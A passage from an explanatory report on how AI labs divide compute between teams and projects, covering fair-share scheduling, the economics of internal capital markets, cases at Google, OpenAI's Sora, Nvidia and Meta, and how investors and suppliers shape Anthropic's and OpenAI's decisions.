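Administrators can also combine the fair-share score with other factors, including how long a job has waited and how many chips it needs. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* gives the example of a site that assigns 70 percent of the weight to fair share and 15 percent each to waiting time and job size. Suppose team C's job needs 80 percent of the cluster and has waited a week, long enough to earn the full waiting score. Its total is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.8, or about 0.45. A small new job from A scores about 0.46 and one from B about 0.35, so C's job would go after A's but before B's. If the administrator moved a little more weight to job size, C's job would go first, so the choice of weights can affect which research happens first.

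### Jobs that need most of the cluster

A large training job needs all its chips at once and keeps them until it ends. *Reducing Fragmentation and Starvation in GPU Clusters through Dynamic Multi-Objective Scheduling* (2025) notes that this causes long delays and can leave a large job waiting forever.

A large job is most likely to get stuck in the queue when the scheduler doesn't account for past use. Suppose two teams have equal rights to some spare chips. One submits a stream of small jobs, and the other submits a single job that needs all the spare chips. Whenever a small job ends, there are enough free chips for another small job but not for the large one. NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* (2026) describes a case like this, in which the larger job waits indefinitely. NVIDIA's scheduler addresses this by tracking past use. Teams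 that have used a lot of spare capacity move down the queue and teams that have been waiting move up, while each team's guaranteed quota stays the same.

Even the first job in the queue may have to wait for enough chips to become free. In the imaginary cluster of 10,000 chips, one run needs 8,000 of them for ten weeks. If three-day experiments fill the cluster and finish at an even rate, the scheduler needs about 2.4 days to collect 8,000 free chips. Each of those chips sits idle for an average of 1.2 days, which wastes about 230,000 chip-hours, or $576,000 at $2.50 an hour. That is less than 2 percent of what the ten-week run will use, but for a one-day job of the same size, the wait would waste more chip-hours than the job itself needs. The scheduler can reduce the waste by running very short jobs on the idle chips.

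Preemption wastes much less computing time. If the experiments save their progress every hour, stopping the ones running on 8,000 chips loses about half an hour of work per chip, or 4,000 chip-hours, plus the time it takes to restart. The researchers running those experiments may then have to wait ten weeks to continue.

### Central ranking, internal prices and fair shares

OpenAI and Google now allocate compute mainly by managers' judgement of which projects matter most. Google Brain used prices, and Slurm's formula uses shares. Each method can also be one layer of a larger system.

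| | Central ranking | Internal prices | Fair shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | The value of every competing project, as judged by leaders | Each researcher's own view of what an experiment is worth | Each team's share, set in advance, and a record of its past use |
| What it rewards | Work that leaders value, and access to leaders | Pooling credits, and waiting for low prices | Using less than the assigned share, and spreading use over time |
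| How people can game it | Exaggerate a project's importance, or appeal to someone powerful | Collect credits from colleagues who have no use for them | Lobby for a larger share at the next budget round |
| A run that needs most of the cluster | Leaders can clear the chips by order | Most researchers have to give up their credits | The run waits for chips, then puts its team at the back of the queue |

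Central ranking depends the most on leaders' judgement. As Ai2 notes, users often know the value of their own jobs better than the organisation does, but they may have reasons to hide it. Dai told Bloomberg that Google researchers who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders find these easier to justify. This is partly what the ranking is meant to achieve, since Google wants a better Gemini, but it also means that leaders hear less about ideas that don't fit their plans. Labs can also use compute to bargain with staff. Goldie said Google offered her more of it when she was about to leave.

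Measuring how efficiently each team uses its chips doesn't solve the problem. Ai2 retells an anecdote from a 2011 paper by Ghodsi and colleagues, in which a search company gave dedicated machines only to jobs with high utilisation. Users responded by adding infinite loops to their code, which kept the machines busy with pointless work.

Prices discourage exaggeration, because a researcher who overstates the value of one experiment has fewer credits left for the next. But the result depends on how the lab distributes credits. If everyone gets the same amount, 30 people working on a fashionable idea can outbid a team of three with a better one, and a small safety team would need extra credits from management to compete. Large runs are also hard to fund. In the invented market of 100 researchers, a run that needs 800 of the 1,000 chips would use up the allowances of 80 people. Former employees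 told Bloomberg that, until fairly recently, models were small enough for a researcher to do a meaningful project without much compute. Brain's market probably suited that period better than the present one.

Fair shares protect small teams best from week to week, because a team with a 5 percent share doesn't have to win an argument each time it wants to run something. Ai2's system also lets a team compare the hours it received with the hours its managers promised. Most of the arguing over compute happens in the budget round, where managers can still cut a team's share. Ai2 considers this an improvement because people argue openly and before the jobs exist.

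A lab that mixes the methods has to decide whether teams get shares of the whole cluster or only of the chips left after leaders reserve some. In the 10,000-chip cluster, a safety team with a 20 percent share of the whole has a right to 2,000 chips on average. If leaders first reserve 8,000 chips for a training run, 20 percent of the rest is only 400 chips.

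## Why do some projects get trained while others lose their chips?

A lab's leaders have to choose between projects before anyone knows what each will produce, and most of their information comes from the people who want the chips. Economists have long studied the same problem with money in large companies, where headquarters collects cash from some divisions and invests it in others. They call this an internal capital market, and their arguments about it apply fairly well to chips.

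### How companies divide money between divisions

Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, argued for leaving the choice to headquarters. A bank can refuse a loan, but only headquarters can take money out of one project and put it into another. Stein called this "winner-picking", and it can create value even if the company can't raise more money. Suppose two teams have 500 chips each. The first team's 200 least useful chips produce work worth $1 million a month, and the second team could use them to produce work worth $3 million a month. The lab would gain $2 million a month by moving those chips, without buying any more.

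Stein's model also implies that headquarters may choose better when it oversees a small, focused set of projects, probably because similar projects are easier to compare. A research chief can rank two language-model experiments by their scores on the same tests, but has no test for comparing a language model with a video app.

All this assumes that headquarters can tell which projects are best. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) argue that when leaders depend on employees for information, employees who care about the decision spend working time finding out what is on the agenda and how to shape it. They also slant or withhold what they know. Milgrom and Roberts call the resulting losses "influence costs", which include bad decisions based on bad information. Their example is the US Congress, which relies on the military to explain what the military needs and can't separate real security concerns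 from rivalry between the services and officers' ambitions. A company can restrict who talks to its decision makers, but then it loses useful information, which is also an influence cost.

Leaders can't credibly commit to ignoring the lobbying. A lab would like to promise a team 500 chips for a year, so that the team gets on with its research and stops defending its budget. But if a better use turns up in the fourth month, the lab is right to take the chips back. Teams can foresee this, so they don't fully believe the promise and they keep lobbying. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, argued that efficient organisations respond by limiting leaders' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organisation. By that reasoning, a lab should fix its small allocations in advance and leave its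 leaders free to decide on the huge training runs.

Divisions can also work against each other. *The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) models how such power struggles affect a company's investments. An NBER summary of an earlier version, *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), uses the example of Gucci handbags and Gucci perfume. The company earns most if both divisions protect the brand, but either manager can raise their own division's profits by damaging it. Managers are more tempted to do this when the divisions differ greatly in resources or opportunities. Headquarters can get them to cooperate, but only by moving money from the division with better prospects to the one with worse prospects.

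Rajan and colleagues tested this on diversified US companies between 1980 and 1993 and found evidence consistent with it. According to the summary, these companies were worth 9.6 percent less on average than comparable companies with a single business, though some were worth more. Scharfstein and Stein reached a similar result with a different model in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*. In that model, headquarters ends up compensating managers to stop them lobbying, and may do so with a bigger budget instead of cash. Strong divisions tend to subsidize weak ones.

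The evidence comes from conglomerates of the 1980s, and some of them may have been worth less for reasons unrelated to their budgets. Unlike unspent cash, idle chip time can't be saved for next year, so a lab has more reason than a conglomerate to keep moving its resources around. Labs don't publish the figures needed to run a similar test on compute.

### A small, likely gain against a large, unlikely one

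Suppose a lab has 500 chips free for a 13-week quarter, and two teams want them. One team has a filter that removes poor training data, and a pilot has already shown a small improvement in the lab's coding model. The other wants to teach models to reason about images and has no results yet. The numbers here are invented:

| | Data filter | Image reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 90% | 10% |
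| Value if it succeeds | $20 million | $400 million |
| Expected value | $18 million | $40 million |
| Cost of chips at $2.50 an hour | $2.7 million | $2.7 million |

The image project is worth more than twice as much on average, but it could still lose its chips for several reasons. One is that the manager who approves it will probably have nothing to show for the quarter. A manager hoping for promotion may care more about that than about the size of a rare success. Milgrom and Roberts, citing work by the economist Bengt Holmström, mention that managers avoid risky but profitable investments that could damage their careers.

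The manager also has to decide whether to believe the 10 percent estimate. Teams that want chips tend to be optimistic, and this one has no pilot to support its number. The image project is worth more than the filter only if its chance of success is above 4.5 percent, because 4.5 percent of $400 million is $18 million. A manager who halves every unsupported estimate would put the chance at 5 percent and narrowly favor the image project. A manager who divides such estimates by three would choose the filter, so the image team could lose the chips because other teams exaggerate, even if its own estimate was honest.

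A delayed payoff is also worth less. If the $40 million comes three years after the filter's payoff, and the lab discounts future gains by 30 percent a year, it is worth about $18.2 million. At 31 percent, the filter is worth more. A lab that could fall behind its competitors within months has some reason to use such a high rate, though it would look strange in most industries. So the filter may be the right choice even if nobody has lobbied or worried about their career.

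The risk matters much less to a lab that backs many such projects. If it funds ten and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. The ten together have an expected value of $400 million, compared with $180 million for ten filters. But if ten managers can each back only one project, each may choose the safer filter, and the lab gets ten filters even though nobody chose that mix for the lab as a whole.

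The image team's best hope is to run its own pilot. If 50 chips for four weeks are enough to show whether the idea works, the lab can find out for about $84,000. If the manager offers 20 chips as a compromise, the pilot may be inconclusive, and the team will have no more evidence when it asks again next quarter.

### Google

Andrew Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI lab, had an idea similar to the image project. In the summer of 2025, he photographed a board game he was playing and asked Gemini, Google's main model, who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could determine this. Dai decided AI needed to get much better at understanding what happens in images, he told Bloomberg in the story carried by the Los Angeles Times.

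Dai discussed the idea with some colleagues, soon concluded that he couldn't get enough compute for it at Google, and left to found Elorian, a start-up that works on visual reasoning. He doesn't describe a formal refusal. An idea dropped this way never becomes a request, so a lab that reviewed every request it had turned down would still miss it. Dai thinks the top labs all feel obliged to build the best coding model, because none wants to be second to build AI that performs as well as humans. Experimental projects with no revenue are then hard to justify.

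Ioannis Antonoglou had plenty of compute for AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. When he later worked on Gemini, he felt that Google was giving too little compute to post-training, even though Gemini was one of the company's highest priorities. He and his colleague Misha Laskin believed that reinforcement learning was the next frontier, and in 2024 they left to found ReflectionAI. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard part of training at the leading labs, so they were right about the direction. It's harder to say whether Google was wrong at the time, because more chips for post-training would have meant fewer for something else, possibly the main training run of the model they wanted to improve.

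Google's reply to Bloomberg, that it balances customers' needs against long-term research, doesn't address either case. Dai and Antonoglou also run companies whose investors presumably believe that Google missed something. People who leave are not representative of everyone who asks for chips. If a thousand researchers ask and ten leave unhappy, journalists will mostly hear from those ten, whether or not the other 990 are content. The ten probably also have enough of a reputation to raise money, so their ideas may be better than the average idea that Google turned down. The story cites current employees who make the same general complaint, but it doesn't name them. These accounts are good evidence of how Google's choices looked to the people who lost out, but an outsider can't judge the choices without knowing what Google did with the chips instead.

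According to Dai, Google paused some research projects for about a quarter in 2024 to make room for a large training run, and some people abandoned their work. The run may well have been worth it, but Brusco and Panunzi point out in *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets* that moving money to its best use can also do harm, because managers who value the budgets they control have less reason to work hard if they expect to lose them. A Google researcher who has been through one pause has a similar reason to avoid projects that another pause would ruin and to pick work that finishes within a quarter.

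Even senior people can lose chips. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, an AI pioneer who had left to start his own company. Less than two years later, according to the Hindustan Times, he told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. Shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. The timing suggests a connection, but the story doesn't quote Shazeer on his reasons, name the other project or include a response from Google. If the other project was better, this may have been the kind of winner-picking that Stein had in mind.

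In the same story, unnamed people say that Demis Hassabis was frustrated by the lack of compute for long-term research. Hassabis ran DeepMind until August 2026, when he became chairman, and had more influence over its research than almost anyone, but a lab's chief can only divide up the chips that the parent company provides. Oren Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, told Bloomberg that "every TPU has three suitors" at Google. The search and cloud businesses also want the chips, and the cloud business had more than $460 billion of signed contracts still to fulfil, nearly double the figure three months earlier. Hassabis's frustration is different evidence from Dai's because he was still in charge at the lab and had no start-up to promote. It is second-hand, though, and the story doesn't include how much compute he thought long-term research should get.

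### OpenAI's research outside language models

Ten current and former OpenAI employees described a similar shortage of compute to the Financial Times, in the February 2026 story carried by The Irish Times. They said the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Several people close to the company said researchers working on anything else often got no compute, or too little to validate their ideas. One former senior employee said there was some willingness in theory to do other research, but anyone who tried it felt like a "second-class citizen".

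Competition explains a lot of this. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent tests and Anthropic's Claude got better at writing code. In the terms of the worked example, OpenAI had started to discount the future more heavily.

According to the story, Jerry Tworek, a vice president who led OpenAI's work on reasoning, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without losing what it already knew. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Tworek left in January after seven years, saying he wanted to do research that was hard to do at OpenAI.

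People familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model design was more promising. If so, they disagreed about the science, OpenAI backed its chief scientist, and better budgeting would not have prevented the dispute. No public evidence shows which of them was right, and it could take years to find out whether Tworek's idea works.

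The Financial Times linked two other departures to the same change of strategy, but chips seem to have had little to do with either. Two people familiar with Andrea Vallone's exit said that Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, had an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was moving away from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. Counting everyone who left over OpenAI's priorities would therefore exaggerate the role of compute.

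Mark Chen replied that foundational research still took most of OpenAI's compute. That can be true even if the employees were right, because research on language models can also be long-term and foundational. The employees' complaints concerned work outside language models, for which Chen gave no figure. His claim is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's rough estimate that all of OpenAI's R&D, including training new models, took about half of its compute spending in 2025. Either the R&D share had risen by February or was higher than Epoch AI estimated, or Chen counts almost everything except serving customers as foundational research. If he defines it that broadly, his statement reveals little about how much compute is available for unusual ideas.

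### Sora

The closure of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is the clearest public example of a lab moving chips from one product to others. OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025 and withdrew the product on 26 April 2026 (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, a Wall Street Journal report (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), describes what happened in between.

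OpenAI's Sora app reached the top of Apple's App Store within a week. It soon had about a million users, but fewer than 500,000 by the following spring. One person familiar with the matter said it was losing roughly $1 million a day. OpenAI was weeks away from finishing a language model code-named Spud, and it needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. Sora's researchers were about to start training a new video model for ChatGPT, but OpenAI worked out what the run would cost and cancelled it.

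If Sora's entire loss of $1 million a day went on computing at $2.50 per chip-hour, it would have paid for roughly 17,000 chips running around the clock. That is about 1 percent of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had available at the end of 2025. The true number could be higher, because any revenue from Sora would have offset part of the computing cost, or lower, because Sora had other expenses. Either way, the app probably used a small part of OpenAI's total computing. But 17,000 chips would be an enormous allotment for most research teams, and the cancelled training run would have needed chips as well.

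OpenAI has been fairly open about its reasons. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company gives computing power to whatever produces the most long-term economic value, and Altman praised employees in a note for accepting "difficult trade-offs". In CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026), the company said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs, and that Sora's researchers would keep studying how to simulate the world to help develop robots. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, OpenAI planned to keep the video model available to software developers until September, so it didn't get all the chips back at once.

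Reports conflict on how much compute the Sora team had before the closure. In February, people familiar with Sora and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, told the Financial Times that those teams felt neglected and short of resources. In March, Jin and Toonkel reported that some OpenAI researchers were surprised by how much compute Sora got, which they could check on an internal dashboard that shows how chips are split between groups. Neither story gives a number. They could both be accurate, since video models need far more compute to train than language models, and an amount that looks generous to a language researcher may still be too little for a competitive video model. The reports may also describe different months, or one may be about chips for research and the other about chips for running the app.

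Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI gave Sora so many chips in 2025 to avoid internal conflict or because it made a bet that failed. Sora's case looks a bit like a pattern described by Rajan and colleagues, in which money flows to a division with poor prospects in a company whose divisions have little in common. The Sora team worked separately from OpenAI's core research group and kept its plans so secret that some former employees called it a start-up within a start-up. But Altman had also compared the app's launch to the release of ChatGPT, and a leader who expects another ChatGPT will naturally give it a lot of chips.

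There is better evidence that OpenAI was right to shut down Sora. The app's downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to the analytics firm Appfigures, cited in The Indian Express' *Why OpenAI is shutting down its viral AI video app Sora*. OpenAI was also behind Anthropic in coding tools, which businesses were clearly willing to pay for. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) argues that unprofitable, energy-intensive products were bound to be cut first ahead of a possible share listing.

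The closure also lost OpenAI a deal with Disney, which had agreed to invest $1 billion in the company and license more than 200 characters for Sora. Many Disney executives learned of the decision less than an hour before the announcement. Two well-informed competitors, Google and xAI, kept developing video models, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*. They may have had different reasons, since Google owns YouTube and xAI is part of the same company as the social network X, so both can show the videos on their own networks.

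OpenAI has also moved chips the other way, from research to a popular product. In a December 2025 video, its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had taken computing power from research teams so that ChatGPT users could generate images. Inc.'s *OpenAI Just Killed Sora and It's All Anthropic's Fault* quotes him as saying this was "really sacrificing the future for the present". Brockman seems to have regretted what research lost, even though he defended the decision. Closing Sora may have been easier because it was already losing users.

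### Nvidia and Meta

Bryan Catanzaro, whose teams at Nvidia lose GPUs to paying customers, told Goldman that getting more compute for them is now one of his main jobs. Milgrom and Roberts count this kind of management time as an influence cost. One of his projects is Nemotron, a family of models that anyone can download. Nvidia makes them to keep developers using its hardware rather than to compete with OpenAI or Anthropic.

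The team worked on Nemotron for a long time before it attracted much attention inside Nvidia. Catanzaro said this changed in the six months before the April 2026 interview, as colleagues came to understand why the work mattered. He credited better "storytelling" and collaboration, among other things, and said Nemotron was "about Nvidia's future" and not a science project. The shortage also pushed the team to make models that need fewer GPUs.

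Nvidia's situation had also changed, because it could no longer count on other companies to build the models that create demand for its chips. Catanzaro's storytelling may have been successful lobbying, but if it helped executives notice this change, it also improved their decision. Influence and information are hard to tell apart, even for the people involved. Catanzaro's account doesn't have the bias of the Google cases, which came from disappointed former employees, but he has an interest in presenting his own project's success as deserved.

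Meta had to weigh its own projects against Anthropic's before it turned down Anthropic's request for chips. The Hindustan Times story doesn't include the arguments on either side or a comment from Meta, but it shows that a lab's internal projects may have to compete with an outside company for chips even if the lab isn't in the business of renting them out.

In the worked example, a tenant would pay $2.7 million to rent the 500 chips for the quarter. Both projects have a much higher expected value, but the rent is certain and arrives within the quarter. Managers who already prefer the data filter for those reasons may find renting out the chips even more attractive.

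### Compute as a reason to stay or leave

Labs have used compute to attract researchers to their main projects and to keep them from resigning. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and is now chief scientist at the AI start-up Goodfire, told Bloomberg that some researchers at the top labs work on language models although their real interests lie elsewhere. He said the "carrot" is compute, promotion and a share in the glory of the big training run, while the "stick" is that those who stay out may get no accelerators at all. If McGrath is right, the number of researchers asking to work on language models is a poor guide to how promising they think the work is.

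When Anna Goldie was about to leave Google, the company offered her more compute. The offer resembles the payments in Scharfstein and Stein's model, where headquarters uses budgets to buy off managers. In that model the money tends to go to weak divisions, whereas Goldie was in a strong position. Her start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, has raised $335 million. An offer like this rewards people for threatening to leave, so other researchers may conclude that they should do the same. The chips also have to come from somebody, probably a colleague who hasn't made a threat.

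Goldie turned the offer down. She said her company has about as much compute as Google had offered her, so quantity alone can't explain her choice. She gained control over how to use it. Dai likewise says that if a start-up pays for a certain amount of compute over the next year, "No one's going to take it away from you." A lab's leaders find it hard to make that promise to their own staff. Milgrom and Roberts argue that the boundaries between independent companies reduce influence costs, because executives at one company can't simply reassign another's resources.

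Independence also makes it harder to reassign chips when a project fails. Gertner, Scharfstein and Stein argued that, compared with bank loans, funding from inside a company weakens managers' drive to act like entrepreneurs but makes it easier to move assets out of projects that are going badly. If Elorian's idea fails, nobody at Google can move Elorian's chips to a better project, so the start-up will have to resell the capacity or find another use for it.

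Some investors now help start-ups get compute as well as money. Y Combinator set up its own cluster in July 2026 after one of its start-ups couldn't find a suitable two-month contract for 120 GPUs, according to the Hindustan Times. At $2.50 an hour per GPU, the contract would have cost about $430,000, so the price may have been less of a problem than suppliers' preference for long contracts. Founders as well known as Goldie can get around this, but a researcher with an equally good idea and no reputation probably can't, and may have to stay at a lab and work on its priorities.

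OpenAI kept Bill Peebles, one of Sora's two creators, by giving him money and responsibility. In the spring of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to hire dozens of OpenAI's top researchers, and Peebles briefly considered an offer. He stayed after OpenAI gave him a raise, according to Jin and Toonkel, and was soon overseeing the training of a new video model and the creation of the Sora app. They don't report that compute was part of the deal, but a lab that persuades someone to stay and run a bigger project has to find chips for it, which may be one reason Sora had so many.

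Peebles has since left anyway. He co-founded a start-up for filmmakers with the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, and in October 2026 the company was in talks with OpenAI about access to Sora, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026). One source told The Information that the start-up would be able to customise the model substantially. If the deal goes ahead and the start-up brings its own compute, OpenAI could earn something from an abandoned project without giving it more chips.

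## How do investors and business partners affect what is trained and tested?

AI labs get much of their money from companies that also sell them chips, rent them data centres or resell their models. An investor could use votes or contract terms to influence what a lab trains, and a supplier could threaten to hold back capacity. A lab may also change its plans without being asked, because it needs growing revenue to attract its next investment and has promised to pay for years of compute. The public evidence for this financial pressure is much stronger than the evidence that investors give labs orders.

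### Votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's investors have very little formal power for the amount of money they have put in. The company went public in November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) put the proceeds at about $119.5 billion, including $26 billion from seven technology companies that bought shares privately. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, which largely separate votes from profits:

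| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the total on most other matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

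The single Class F share outvotes all other shareholders combined on ordinary matters. Four of the seven founders can decide how it votes, according to a Barron's article carried by Mint. A founder keeps a say in that vote until they have sold or given away 98 percent of the stock they held at the listing. Dario Amodei owns about 1.3 percent of Anthropic, so he could reduce his stake to less than 0.03 percent and still help control the company.

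Amazon's shares carry no votes, and it has no board seat or observer at board meetings, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Its contract also caps its stake at 12 percent. If Amazon or Google sold shares to an unrelated buyer, those shares would generally gain votes, but the founders would still have their 50.1 percent.

Anthropic warns investors in a filing that it may act against their interests. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, quotes an early copy of the filing, which warns of decisions that may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. This gives its directors legal protection if they delay a profitable model, but doesn't require them to delay it.

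The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to ensure that someone without a financial interest oversees that balance. Its trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The trust can elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors, but it generally has no vote on other shareholder matters. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that it also can't dismiss the chief executive directly. If the trustees wanted more compute for safety tests, they would have to elect directors who agreed, and those directors would have to persuade Amodei or replace him.

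The founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they vote together, according to thezvi's detailed review of the S-1. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, according to contracts that Anthropic filed with the S-1 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Two charities have given Amodei the right to vote their shares.

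*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, raised the concern that stockholders might be able to override the trust. Under the new structure, insiders are best placed to do so. This reduces the threat from outside investors but also makes the trust a weaker check on the founders. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and considers it good for governance but not really an AI safety body.

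Founders who keep control still have a personal interest in the share price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) cites an estimate that Amodei was worth $19.8 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares. This weakens the personal incentive, but a higher price also means more money for the causes they support.

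### Microsoft and OpenAI

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of OpenAI, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions, according to Fortune (2026). The magazine interviewed Fried, a scholar of such arrangements, who doubts that this one constrains the directors any more than the old one did in 2023. Fried says Altman selected the current board, and nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on it.

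The events at OpenAI in November 2023 are the best evidence that an investor can have a lot of power at a lab without any votes. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. When the board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any employees who followed. Nearly all of the staff threatened to accept, and Altman was back as chief executive within five days. The offer was credible because Microsoft had the chips and the rights to use OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued similar work there.

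Microsoft also used to control where OpenAI trained its models. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider when it first invested in 2019, so the size of OpenAI's training runs depended on how much capacity Microsoft was willing to build. In January 2025 Microsoft loosened this to a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could take a new order elsewhere if Microsoft turned it down. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, in an agreement that left it with about 27 percent of OpenAI and in which OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

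OpenAI remained somewhat dependent on Microsoft. It has warned that any change in their relationship could harm its business, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rift* (2026).

Microsoft has had a formal role in safety reviews through a board that it and OpenAI set up to examine powerful models before release. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without waiting for this board's approval. Microsoft at first denied the report, then confirmed that it had run small tests and said that the board had approved the model later. Microsoft was using an already trained model in its own product, so the case doesn't show that it told OpenAI what to train or how to test it.

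### Suppliers that own part of their customer

Anthropic depends on several companies that are its suppliers, shareholders and competitors at the same time. The commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft in this table come from a Bloomberg story in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The SpaceX figure comes from the S-1, as quoted by Hindustan Times. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic's anchor investors?* lists what each company agreed to invest at the listing.

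| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Stake in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 | Nearly 10%, and $10 billion invested at the listing |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion through April 2036 | Close to 11% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | $1 billion invested at the listing |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Not among the companies that bought shares privately at the listing |
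| Broadcom | Chip rent, of which notes can cover up to $42 billion | $1 billion invested at the listing |
| Nvidia | Up to $86 billion to rent Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies | $10 billion invested at the listing |

The ownership percentages depend on how one counts shares that haven't been issued yet. Bloomberg calculates that Amazon owned roughly 9 percent before the listing, while Financial Express puts the figure close to 11 percent.

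A large stake probably makes a supplier less likely to cut a lab off. Google's shares in Anthropic were worth about $149 billion at the listing price, so if it withheld chips, it would lose both rental income and value on its shares. SpaceX has less reason to keep supplying Anthropic. Its own lab, xAI, competes with Anthropic, and if SpaceX has no stake, it gains only the rent from Anthropic's success. Its contract also ends sooner than Google's or Amazon's. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX has grown much larger since the first lease in May, and will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running.

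Anthropic has limited the danger by using many suppliers. Google, Amazon and SpaceX each account for roughly an eighth of the $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases that Barron's found in the filing. But losing one supplier could still halt a large training run.

The financing contracts affect Anthropic's choice of hardware more directly. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each conditional on Anthropic reaching a computing capacity milestone. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of rent for chips. Rijo reports that Anthropic can't draw any of the $42 billion as cash. It therefore can't use the money to hire safety researchers or rent Nvidia chips, and it has a strong incentive to design its training runs for the hardware Broadcom leases to it.

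Broadcom charges 9 percent annual interest on the notes, or 13 percent on those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and adds the interest to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent with notes and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

One of Google's funding terms could affect how Anthropic divides compute between research and customers. Google can tie up to $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, although Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public version. If Anthropic were $500 million short of a target near the end of a quarter, it could close the gap by moving about $70 million of compute from research to customers, based on its average of nearly $7 in revenue per dollar of serving costs. Access to billions of dollars might seem worth giving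 up some experiments. Anthropic may never have faced this choice, and it has enough cash to afford to miss a target, but a lab in a weaker financial position would find it hard not to move the compute.

The cloud companies also bring in customers. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, up from 11 percent in 2023. The cloud companies bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Anthropic warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. It therefore has to keep Claude good enough at what business customers want that the cloud companies would lose sales by favouring their own models. This presumably helps the case for training runs aimed at coding and office work.

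OpenAI also has investors that supply its computing power. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reportedly pointed out that much of a $122 billion funding round would come from two of them, Amazon and Nvidia, and considered this a risk (Outlook Business, *OpenAI IPO Tensions*, 2026).

### Showing investors growth

Labs now compete for investors partly by showing how much compute they have. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by the journalist Kim, reports that OpenAI compared its 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 with an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic, and expected Anthropic to reach only 7 or 8 by the end of 2027. OpenAI said it had already identified more than 8 gigawatts and was planning for 30 by 2030.

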